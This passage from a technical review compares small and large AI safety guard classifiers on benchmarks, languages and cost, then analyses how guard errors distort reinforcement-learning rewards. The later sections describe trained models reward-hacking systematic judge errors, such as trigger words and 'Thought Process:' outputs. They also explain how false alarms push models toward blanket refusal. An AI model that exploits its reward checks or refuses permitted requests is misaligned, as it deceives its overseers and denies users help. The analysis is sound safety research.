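GLiGuard's input includes the possible labels, each preceded by a marker. The encoder processes the labels and the text together, and a small network turns the vector at each marker into a score for that label. Besides deciding whether text is safe or unsafe, GLiGuard scores 14 categories of harm. WildGuard's data lacks category labels for individual items in the form GLiGuard needs, so GPT-4.1 generated them. Fastino Labs describes the original labels as human annotations, although most of them come from GPT-4.

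The table shows F1 scores as *GLiGuard* reports them.

| Test set | GLiGuard 0.3B | WildGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.688 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.861 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.977 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| HarmBench prompts | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Average, prompts | 0.877 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
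| HarmBench replies | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.872 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.845 | 0.642 | 0.705 |
| BeaverTails | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| XSTest replies | 0.743 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| Average, replies | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.841 |

On prompts, GLiGuard's average is 1.7 points below that of PolyGuard 7B (0.894), the best of the larger guards, and nearly level with WildGuard's. On replies, its average is 1.4 points below Qwen3Guard 8B's and slightly above WildGuard's.

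GLiGuard's result on replies depends on SafeRLHF, where it leads Qwen3Guard by 14 points and WildGuard by 20. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 0.821 on replies, compared with 0.885 for WildGuard and 0.886 for Qwen3Guard, so the gap grows from about one point to more than six. The SafeRLHF lead would be remarkable for a small encoder trained on WildGuard's own data. Paired replies make Rao and colleagues' version of SafeRLHF unusually hard, and a different sample could explain the lead, but *GLiGuard* doesn't give the number or mix of its test items.

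GLiGuard's lowest score on replies is on XSTest. If the items are the 446 replies that Rao and colleagues collected and both guards catch 95% of the harmful ones, the F1 scores imply that WildGuard wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless replies and GLiGuard about 13%. GLiGuard's errors on prompts suggest a similar weakness. It flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter and a complaint about having to "punish" bad people, apparently because of single words. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

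Fastino Labs argues that many apparent errors are actually labeling mistakes, and some clearly are. One test set, for example, labels a request for a hit man as safe. But the company looked only at cases where its own guard disagreed with the label, as in the review of GuardReasoner's errors, and it doesn't say how many it checked.

The rule for combining labels also makes the prompt average look better. GLiGuard calls an item unsafe if the main classifier labels it unsafe or if any harm category is flagged. The main classifier alone averages 0.870, and the rule raises this to 0.877. The whole gain comes from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain no safe prompts. On OpenAI Moderation, the rule lowers F1 from 0.730 to 0.690. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably do better without the rule.

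### DuoGuard

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DuoGuard, a 0.5B guard model that covers four languages. It is slightly too large for the range covered here, but it shows what a small decoder can do with much more data. The team started from a Qwen2.5 model and replaced its last layer with one that scores 12 categories of harm. They collected about 2.1 million labelled examples from public datasets, 81% of them in English. They also trained a second model to generate new examples from the labelled ones, rewarding it for those that DuoGuard misclassified, and used these in DuoGuard's next round of training.

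On six English test sets, DuoGuard averages an F1 of 0.749, against 0.634 for Llama Guard 3 8B. More than half of this lead comes from RTP-LX, a set of toxic text on which DuoGuard scores 0.917 and Llama Guard 0.485. This gap may be due more to Meta's content policy, which leaves out profanity, than to a difference in ability. Llama Guard 3 8B scores higher on OpenAI Moderation (0.790 against 0.708) and XSTest (0.884 against 0.823).

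Deng and colleagues also report that DuoGuard beats Llama Guard 3 1B by about 30 points, but this comparison is almost certainly invalid. Their F1 scores for the 1B guard on XSTest, OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and BeaverTails are 0.43, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.52. These are close to what a coin toss would score on the usual versions of those datasets, which is about 0.47, 0.38, 0.20 and 0.53. Meta reports 0.82 for the same guard on XSTest. As in the Poly-Guard benchmark, the testers probably ran the model incorrectly.

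WildGuard would be a better comparison, but Deng and colleagues didn't include it. On the three test sets that also appear in Rao and colleagues' results (OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and BeaverTails), DuoGuard averages 0.757 and WildGuard 0.758. The two teams may have used different samples, so these averages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a 0.5B decoder can get close to a 7B guard if it has over 20 times as much training data.

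Deng and colleagues also trained larger models on the same final data. Average English F1 was 0.749 for the 0.5B Qwen model, 0.757 for a 1B Llama model and 0.762 for the 1.5B Qwen model. Tripling the size of the Qwen model added only 1.3 points, further evidence that most of the gain from size comes below half a billion parameters.

### Speed and memory

Lee and colleagues measured the cost of running three guards on WildGuardTest with an A100, a data-centre graphics card:

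| Guard | Peak memory | Time per token | Cost of the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | 22.6 GB | 722 µs | $0.180 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 28.8 GB | 173 µs | $0.083 |
| 435M student | 3.4 GB | 43 µs | $0.022 |

The 184M student needs 1.9 GB of memory, about an eighth of what its teacher needs, and a quarter of the time and money. It loses less than three points of F1. The 71M student needs only about 0.9 GB but loses nine points. Whether the further saving is worth that loss depends on the device, but the 184M student looks like a better compromise.

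A guard's speed depends on how much text it generates as well as on its size. WildGuard is slower than the larger Llama Guard 3, probably because it generates answers to three questions. In Fastino Labs' tests, also on an A100, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for a text of 64 tokens, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 421 for Qwen3Guard 4B. ShieldGemma 27B took only 85, because it produces a single "Yes" or "No". An operator could therefore save a lot of time by reading the scores of one token, without switching to a smaller guard. For texts of 1,024 tokens, GLiGuard's speed advantage over Qwen3Guard 8B shrinks from about 16-fold to less than sevenfold.

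Deng and colleagues report that DuoGuard takes 16 milliseconds per input and Llama Guard 3 8B takes 59. These timings imply a speedup of about 3.6-fold, but they variously describe it as 4.5-fold, threefold and over 2.5-fold.

Small guards also take less compute to retrain on new attacks, which could partly make up for their weakness on unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful conversations disguised by a character encoding. Neither the 435M student nor its teacher could detect them at first. After 200 training steps on a mix of these and WildGuard's data, the student's AUPRC on the encoded conversations rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, and it stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3 took about twice as long to train and still did poorly on the encoded conversations. The paper doesn't clearly separate the encoded examples used for training from those used for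 testing, so the student may have memorised some of them.

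## Languages and subjects where small guards lose most

On one collection of prompts, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard's 0.6B version is two points below the 8B version's in English and 13 points below in Arabic. Small guards lose less accuracy on specialist subjects such as finance and medicine, as long as their training data covers those subjects.

### Qwen3Guard in 40 languages

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for prompts in 40 languages from RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text, and for replies in 17 languages from PolyGuard's test set. The table shows F1 in strict mode, where controversial items count as unsafe, and each language's share of the guard's 1.19 million training examples. The last row averages the remaining languages, 30 for prompts and 8 for replies.

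| Language | Share of training data | Prompts, 0.6B | Prompts, 4B | Prompts, 8B | Replies, 0.6B | Replies, 4B | Replies, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 0.852 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.740 | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| English | 21.9% | 0.902 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.757 | 0.793 | 0.784 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.752 | 0.760 | 0.778 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 0.682 | 0.738 | 0.753 | – | – | – |
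| Russian | 5.4% | 0.857 | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.759 | 0.790 | 0.782 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 0.757 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.786 | 0.772 |
| French | 3.0% | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.768 |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 0.853 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.760 | 0.790 | 0.773 |
| Italian | 2.7% | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.880 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.767 |
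| Other languages | – | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.839 | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.770 |

Averaged over all 40 languages, F1 on prompts is 0.748 at 0.6B, 0.816 at 4B and 0.850 at 8B. The ten-point gain from 0.6B to 8B is more than five times the gain in English, and two thirds of it comes between 0.6B and 4B.

ShieldGemma shows a similar pattern at larger sizes. In the Qwen team's tests on RTP-LX, the 27B version beats the 9B version by only 0.3 points in English, but by 8.9 in Arabic and by an average of 6.6 in the 30 less common languages.

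Some of these gaps may come from thresholds, because the small guard might flag Arabic less readily. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's gain from 0.6B to 8B shrinks to 4.1 points in Arabic but grows from 3.6 to 13.8 in Spanish, while F1 in Japanese falls by 1.9. Results for individual languages therefore depend heavily on the mode. In both modes, however, the 30 less common languages gain more than English, with gains of 6.4 and 0.9 points respectively in loose mode.

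The small guard loses much less on replies. Average strict F1 over the 17 languages is 0.739 at 0.6B, 0.777 at 4B and 0.772 at 8B, so the 4B guard does as well as the 8B. The 0.6B guard scores the same in Arabic as in English, which suggests it handles Arabic well enough for this task.

The reply test may be too easy on small guards, though, because it uses translated text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that machine translation often loses local expressions and culturally specific meanings that matter for judging harm. The Qwen team also used machine translation for its guard's training data, so the test's replies probably resemble the examples used to train the guard at every size.

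Despite its losses, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard would suit an operator with Arabic traffic far better than the 7B WildGuard, which scores 0.939 on English RTP-LX prompts but only 0.173 on Arabic ones.

### Llama Guard 3 in nine languages

Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 are much less regular. Each cell below gives the F1 score followed by the false positive rate, both of which Fedorov and colleagues report on Meta's internal test.

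| Language | 8B | 1B | 1B, compressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.851 / 0.060 | 0.847 / 0.135 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.840 / 0.084 | 0.855 / 0.084 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.798 / 0.108 | 0.844 / 0.112 |
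| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.815 / 0.088 | 0.782 / 0.104 |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.819 / 0.099 | 0.825 / 0.130 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 |

The uncompressed 1B guard trails the 8B guard by 7.1 points of F1 in Vietnamese, 6.2 in Portuguese and 5.6 in Hindi, but by only 0.4 in French. In Italian it leads by 2.4. Across the eight languages other than English, it trails by an average of 3.4 points, slightly less than the four points it trails by in English.

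The 1B guard's lead in Italian comes partly from flagging more text. It wrongly flags 11.1% of the safe Italian items, compared with 3.8% for the 8B guard. If half the items are harmful, the F1 scores imply that it also catches 90% of the harmful ones, compared with 80%. In Vietnamese, under the same assumption, the 1B guard wrongly flags more safe items and misses more harmful ones than the 8B guard, so a different threshold wouldn't explain why it does worse.

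Chance probably accounts for much of the remaining irregularity. Meta doesn't state the size of the test, but with 500 items per language, half of them harmful, each F1 score would have a margin of error of about three points. The compressed guard's results also look noisy. It scores 4.6 points higher than the ordinary 1B guard in Portuguese and 6.6 lower in French, with no obvious reason why compression would help in one language and hurt in the other. The two small guards have identical figures in Italian, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

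The test items seem to differ between languages too. GPT-4 scores lower in German (0.691) than in Hindi (0.709) or Vietnamese (0.741), although it almost certainly knows German better. The losses in Vietnamese and Hindi are large enough to take seriously, but the loss in Portuguese is doubtful because the compressed guard recovers most of it.

### Reasoning traces and refusals

Size makes almost no difference on two other tasks. One is classifying reasoning traces, the working that reasoning models write before they answer. The Qwen team gave these models questions from BeaverTails and had people label the resulting traces. Qwen3Guard's strict F1 on them is 0.836 at 0.6B and 0.840 at both 4B and 8B. The small guard may handle these long, informal texts well because the training data included traces from several reasoning models. WildGuard, which came out before such models were common, scores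 0.714.

The other task is detecting refusals. On WildGuardTest, F1 is 0.894 at 0.6B, 0.902 at 4B and 0.900 at 8B, all slightly above WildGuard's score. On XSTest, the 0.6B guard scores 0.933 and the 8B guard 0.926. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, which even a small model can learn.

### Finance, medicine and law

Specialist subjects ought to be harder for small guards, because recognising a harmful request can take knowledge of the field. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead people about what the asset is worth.

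To train a guard for such cases, the team had GPT-4o write prompts around 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. Three other language models labelled the prompts and their replies. The training set has 56,653 items, about 20,000 of them on the three subjects, and a separate test set has 2,275 specialist items. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the training set, with these F1 scores:

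| Size | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies | Public prompts | Public replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.896 | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.697 |
| 3B | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.787 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| 14B | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.877 | 0.790 |

The smallest guard trails the largest by 5.7 points on specialist prompts and by more than nine points on the public test sets, which cover general harms. The four sizes are effectively tied on specialist replies, where three training runs of the 7B guard scored from 0.914 to 0.933, a wider range than the differences between sizes.

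The specialist gap is the smaller one, probably because the specialist test items come from the same process as a third of the training set. When the 7B guard is trained without the specialist examples, its F1 on specialist prompts drops from 0.933 to 0.853, below the 0.896 of the 1.5B guard trained with them.

The test may also require less expertise than it seems. Some of its harmful requests contain giveaway words such as "evade" or "manipulate", which a guard can detect without financial expertise. The medical and legal labels are also uncertain, because experts checked only the finance items. Even for those, the experts could see the models' labels while checking. In one published example, two of the three labelling models labelled a question about Durkan's test, a check for carpal tunnel syndrome, as harmful. A guard with more medical knowledge might lose points for classifying such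 a question as safe.

Choi and colleagues don't break down the results for different guard sizes by subject. Medicine looks like the hardest of the three subjects for classifying replies, since the 7B guard scores 0.862 there, compared with 0.924 in law and 0.967 in finance.

### Harms defined by Chinese rules

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) tests guards on 31 types of harm based on Chinese regulations, ranging from violations of "core socialist values" to commercial misconduct. In many of the 51,745 test prompts, homophones, irony or cultural allusions obscure the meaning. Qwen3Guard's strict F1 is 0.740 at 0.6B, 0.763 at 4B and 0.774 at 8B.

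The reported gain of 3.5 points may be too low, because the same paper's other results for the larger Qwen3Guards look wrong. On WildGuardTest prompts in Chinese, Yu and colleagues report a strict F1 of 0.731 for the 8B guard, while the Qwen team reports 0.880. On Chinese replies, Yu and colleagues' averages fall from 0.804 at 0.6B to 0.591 at 8B, while the Qwen team found a gain of about one point on a partly different group of test sets. The two teams used different translations, but that seems unlikely to explain such large differences. On its own test of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, the Qwen team found a gain of 4.3 points, from 0.843 to 0.886.

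Yu and colleagues' guard, CHILLGuard, scores 0.827 at 1.7B, 0.894 at 4B and 0.898 at 8B, so nearly all of the gain comes between 1.7B and 4B. The gap between the 1.7B and 8B models is smallest for infringements of people's rights and interests (3.5 points) and largest for failures to meet the safety demands of specific services (10.8 points).

The gap between CHILLGuard's 1.7B and 8B guards also depends on how the team trained them. After training on the original 405,007 examples alone, the 1.7B guard was 15.1 points behind. The gap fell to 7.0 points when the team had a second model rewrite the training prompts to make them harder. The team then trained the rewriting model to prefer versions that fooled the guard. With a standard method of preference training, the gap widened to 16.3 points, and with the team's modified method it shrank to 7.1. Harder examples seem to help the small guard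 most, but its scores vary so much between methods that a single run of each is weak evidence.

### Missing knowledge or thin training data

A small guard might do badly in a language or subject because its base model learned too little about it in pretraining (the earlier training on general text), or because the guard training included too few examples. For specialist subjects, ExpGuard's results favour the second explanation, at least when the test resembles the added training data. More labelled examples would help less with the hazards that Meta says require up-to-date facts.

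A shortage of training data can't fully explain why small guards lose more accuracy in some languages than in others. Qwen3Guard was trained on about 118,000 Korean examples, more than WildGuard's entire training set, and about 35,000 French ones. Yet its 0.6B model scores 9.1 points lower than its 8B model on Korean prompts and only 3.5 points lower on French ones. French is closer to English than Korean is, which probably helps a small model apply what it learned from English examples.

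Results from general-purpose models are further evidence that pretraining matters. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) gave models a written content policy and a conversation, and asked whether the chatbot had broken the policy. In English, an 8B Qwen model had an F1 of 0.980 and a 32B one 0.986. When the conversations were in ten African languages and the policy was still in English, they scored 0.687 and 0.809. A shortage of guard examples can't explain this 12-point gap between the two models, because neither had any guard training.

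But the gap fell to 1.6 points when the policy was also in the African language. In that setting, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.520 at 120B, compared with 0.783 at 20B, so a larger model does not reliably make up for weak language coverage.

More training data can also help guards in languages other than English. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on data in English and ten Indic languages. Its average F1 in the Indic languages is only 1.2 points lower than in English on prompts and 1.0 point lower on replies. These figures compare languages rather than model sizes, but they suggest that a guard can do well outside English with enough examples.

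Small guards probably lose accuracy in some languages more because of their pretraining than their guard data, and the reverse is probably true for specialist subjects. To test this for Arabic, researchers could train 0.6B and 8B guards on increasing amounts of Arabic guard data and compare their recall at the same false positive rate. If the gap closed, the likely cause would be too little guard data. If it remained, they could train the 0.6B base model on more ordinary Arabic text and repeat the guard training. An improvement would suggest that the model hadn't known enough Arabic.

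*CREST* (2025) presents an encoder trained on safety data in 13 languages and meant to work in 100. Training such a guard at several sizes would show how size affects accuracy in the other 87 languages, which appear only in its pretraining data.

Researchers could also look at which prompts a small guard gets wrong. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the general difficulty of a language from the extra difficulty of particular prompts in it. The paper applies this method to chat models, but it could also work for guards. If a small guard did worse on nearly all Arabic prompts, the likely cause would be poor knowledge of Arabic. If it did worse on only a few types of harm, its training data may have lacked examples of them.

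## How classification errors become reward errors

When a guard supplies the reward signal, a missed harm rewards a harmful reply, and a false alarm withholds reward from a safe one. Guards' errors follow patterns, and a trained model can learn to produce the kinds of reply that a guard misjudges. One such pattern can do more damage than a drop of several points in F1. If Llama Guard 3's errors were random instead, replacing the 8B guard with the 1B guard would weaken the signal by about a tenth, and longer training could mostly make up for that.

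### The reward gap

Suppose a guard gives a reward of 1 to replies it labels safe and 0 to replies it flags. Let t be its recall and f its false positive rate. A safe reply passes with probability 1 − f and a harmful one with probability 1 − t, and these are also their expected rewards. The gap between them is

(1 − f) − (1 − t) = t − f

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect guard, 0 for a guard whose verdicts are unrelated to harm, and negative for a guard that flags safe replies at a higher rate than harmful ones.

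Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor for programs that check answers. With a true reward of 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a harmful one, their result becomes

expected reward = (t − f) × true reward + (1 − t)

Many training methods compare replies to the same prompt, so the constant 1 − t cancels and only t − f remains. Papers on noisy rewards use "false positive" for a bad answer that earns a reward, which for a guard is a harmful reply that it misses. Here the term means a safe reply that the guard flags, as is usual for guards.

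Meta doesn't publish t for Llama Guard 3, but if half the test items are harmful, the earlier formula for F1 gives

t = F1 × (1 + f) / (2 − F1)

The table applies this to the English results that Fedorov and colleagues report. The last four rows use formulas explained below.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| False positive rate, f | 0.040 | 0.090 |
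| Recall, t, with equal classes | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Reward gap, t − f | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Right preference labels | 88% | 81% |
| Reversed preference labels | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Ties | 11% | 18% |
| Chance that at least one of 16 harmful replies passes | 73% | 84% |

These figures are probably optimistic because they come from Meta's own test. On IBM's public data, with both guards set to wrongly flag 10% of safe items, the gaps would be only 0.55 and 0.45.

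### Preference labels

Some training methods learn from preference labels instead of scores. Given one safe and one harmful reply to the same prompt, a guard produces the right label if it passes the safe reply and flags the harmful one. If its two verdicts are independent, the probabilities are:

- right: (1 − f) × t
- reversed: f × (1 − t)
- tied: everything else, when the guard passes both replies or flags both

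Subtracting the second probability from the first gives t − f again. If the trainer discards ties, 0.4% of the 8B guard's remaining labels and 1.2% of the 1B guard's are wrong. To collect 1,000 correct labels, the trainer would then need about 1,130 pairs with the 8B guard and 1,235 with the 1B guard. Discarding ties is better than breaking them with a coin toss, which would raise the share of wrong labels to 6% for the 8B guard and 10% for the 1B guard.

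Random errors at these rates should do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model (a model trained on preference labels to score replies) was still 88.5% accurate on safety comparisons when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 87.8% accurate when half were.

The independence assumption is doubtful for replies to the same prompt, since an alarming prompt may lead a guard to flag both. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that such shared errors can be less harmful than independent ones. They flipped rewards at a rate of 10% while training an 8B model to write code. The model's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when each flip reversed the rewards of all replies to a prompt, and 0.864 when flips hit individual replies. Individual flips do more harm because they disturb the comparisons between replies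 for many more prompts.

### What random errors cost

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the reply is actually good or bad. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the prompt or reply, such as a keyword or format.

The cost of random errors is easiest to calculate for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The trained model writes several replies to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes replies with positive results more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how this changes the probability p of a bad reply in a simplified model:

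rate of change of p = −η × (t − f) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If t − f is positive, training makes bad replies rarer, and the size of t − f affects only how quickly this happens. If t − f is negative, training makes bad replies more common.

When half the replies are harmful, σ is about 0.5 for both Llama Guards, so the 1B guard needs about 10% more training for the same progress. The difference grows as harmful replies become rare, because nearly all the variation in reward then comes from false alarms and σ approaches √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.20 for the 8B guard and 0.29 for the 1B guard. In this model, reaching the same low rate of harmful replies eventually takes about 60% longer with the 1B guard.

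Some models have learned despite much more noise than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect rewards. In one, a 7B Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. That noise corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. But in the same study, an 8B Llama model collapsed with 30% of the questions flipped, which the theory doesn't predict.

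Random errors can also worsen the final result, as the analysis in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds. One reason is that training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

odds of a safe reply = starting odds × exp((t − f) / β)

If half of the model's replies were harmful before training and β = 0.2, training with the 8B guard would leave 1.2% of replies harmful, and training with the 1B guard would leave 1.8%. More training wouldn't close that gap, but a smaller β would.

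If the error rates are known, Cai and colleagues' correction removes the bias from random errors by replacing each reward r with (r − (1 − t)) / (t − f). With the 1B guard, a reply that passes would receive 1.11 and a flagged one −0.14, so rewards would average 1 for safe replies and 0 for harmful ones. The trainer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also assumes that t and f are the same for every reply, though Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on content.

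### Repeated tries

Reinforcement learning samples many replies, and a harmful one needs to pass only once to earn a reward. If a guard's errors on n harmful replies are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − tⁿ

The chance that the guard misses a single harmful reply is 8% for the 8B guard and 11% for the 1B guard. With 16 such replies, the chance that it misses at least one is 73% and 84%, and with 64 it is above 99% for both. Search therefore also erodes the larger guard's advantage. On IBM's data, where both guards miss far more, the chance exceeds 99.9% for both with only 16 replies.

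A single missed harmful reply can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 replies in a GRPO group are harmful. If the guard flags every one, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If the guard misses one, normalisation gives that reply an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others −0.26. The model then learns from the group only because of the guard's mistake, and the update makes that harmful reply more likely.

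Systematic classifier errors affect training more than random ones because they keep rewarding the same kind of reply, so their effects accumulate. Random errors reward a different kind of reply each time, and their effects largely cancel out.

### Errors that the trained model can repeat

The 8B guard misses 8% of harmful replies under the equal-classes assumption. Suppose all of these misses are replies in one style, which the guard never flags, and it catches every other harmful reply. Its recall and F1 would be the same as if the errors were random. But a harmful reply in that style would always earn a reward of 1, while a safe reply would earn 0.96 on average because of false alarms. The reward gap would be −0.04, so training would favour harmful replies in that style over safe ones. As the model used the style more, the guard's recall on the model's own replies would fall from 0.92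 towards zero.

Real guards probably have milder versions of this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* argues that training a guard to predict a single verdict encourages it to rely on shortcuts, because it can fit the training examples using any feature that separates them. In one of the paper's examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt could reverse a guard's verdict.

Egashira and colleagues tested how much such patterns matter by training two small models on arithmetic with a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning. Systematic rewards for wrong answers did much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving at about 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under an accurate checker. When the checker accepted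 any answer containing "python", accuracy fell below 1% because the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results.

The two triggers had different effects because they appeared alongside different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true normalised reward of replies that contain it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. If a guard passed every reply that opened with a safety warning, for example, the damage would depend on whether such replies were otherwise safer or more harmful than average.

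A lower initial error rate doesn't guarantee a better result. In one version of the experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct number, whether too high or too low. Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the correct number reduced the initial errors but led to worse training, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. By the same logic, a guard with a higher F1 could train a less safe model if its errors are easier to exploit.

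Models also find such patterns in ordinary AI judges, without researchers planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that, when models grade their own answers, errors tied to the trained model do substantially more harm than independent errors at the same rate. This could matter for guards that share a starting model with the model they are used to train.

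In a rare comparison of judges of different sizes, Plesner and colleagues trained an 8B model to write code, using a judge model's predictions of whether the code would pass its tests as the reward. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30B judge and 0.704 with a 4B judge. With the 4B judge, the true score then fell while the rewards kept rising, as one would expect if the model was exploiting the judge's errors. A larger judge may therefore be harder to exploit, but the evidence is weak because Plesner and colleagues ran each judge once, tested only coding, and used judges that may differ in more ways than size.

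Combining guards helps only if they make different mistakes. About 0.9% of harmful replies would get past both Llama Guards if their misses were independent, but 8% would if the 1B guard missed everything that the 8B guard misses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging several judges doesn't remove errors they share, and that a model can still exploit those errors if they depend on the reply. Many open guards were trained on the same few public datasets, so they probably share some errors.

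### Why false positives favour refusal

Even a perfect guard gives a trained model no reason to answer a harmless question, because a refusal and a helpful answer are both safe and both earn 1. False positives break this tie in favour of refusing. If a guard wrongly flags a share f_a of helpful answers and a share f_r of refusals, the expected advantage of refusing is

(1 − f_r) − (1 − f_a) = f_a − f_r

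Refusals rarely contain anything alarming, so f_r is probably close to zero. If it is zero and half the safe items in Meta's test were refusals, the 1B guard's false positive rate of 9% means that it flags 18% of helpful answers, and the 8B guard flags 8%. In pairs of a helpful answer and a refusal, the 1B guard would then rank the refusal higher 18% of the time and tie the two otherwise, so discarding ties would leave only labels that favour the refusal.

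This kind of error may do more harm with guards than in the literature on noisy rewards, where it looks fairly harmless. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. It still had to solve the problem, so learning was only delayed. With a guard, the easiest way to avoid false alarms is to refuse, and the guard doesn't require the model to do anything useful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* warns that a model trained only for safety might learn to refuse every request.

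As training makes harmful replies rarer, the pressure to refuse becomes a larger part of the reward signal. Once only 1% of replies are harmful, about 81% of the 8B guard's flags and 91% of the 1B guard's are on safe replies. From then on, the model being trained can earn more reward by avoiding false alarms than by eliminating the remaining harmful replies.

### Using the harm probability as the reward

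A trainer can also use 1 minus the guard's harm probability as the reward, which gives the model more to learn from than a yes/no verdict. F1 doesn't show whether this is safe, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each item falls. One guard might give every harmful reply a harm probability of 0.51 and every safe one 0.49, while another gives 0.99 and 0.01. Both have a perfect F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but the reward gap between safe and harmful replies is 0.02 for the first guard and 0.98 for the second.

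GRPO's normalisation would remove that difference in scale, but it can't fix probabilities that are wrong for particular kinds of reply. Suppose a guard gives a refusal a harm probability of 0.01 and a detailed answer about medicine 0.30. Both earn 1 under yes/no verdicts, but the refusal earns 0.29 more when the reward uses probabilities. That penalty is reasonable if the guard is well calibrated, because about 30% of such answers are then harmful. If only 2% are, most of the penalty is a systematic error that pushes the model towards refusing. The earlier calibration tests showed that guards with a high F1 can still be badly overconfident.

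Noise in the probabilities can also favour bad replies if it is larger for them than for good ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses best-of-N selection, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on the reply's quality, then as N grows, the quality of the chosen reply approaches the level at which the spread is largest. If that level is below average, selection eventually does worse than choosing at random.

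For example, suppose safe replies have a true score of 1 and the guard's errors on them have a spread of 0.5, while harmful replies have a true score of 0 and errors with a spread of 1. With about 27 replies of each kind, the highest-scoring harmful reply matches the highest-scoring safe one on average. With many more, the harmful one usually scores higher. The errors average zero for both kinds of reply, so checking the guard's average error wouldn't reveal the problem.

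### Drift away from the test set

A guard's t and f are averages over a particular set of replies, so they may change as training changes the replies. Even without training, a guard's accuracy can vary widely from one chatbot's replies to another's, as it did for one of NVIDIA's Aegis guards. A trained model might drift towards unfamiliar wording because it is learning something new, or because unfamiliar wording receives undeserved rewards.

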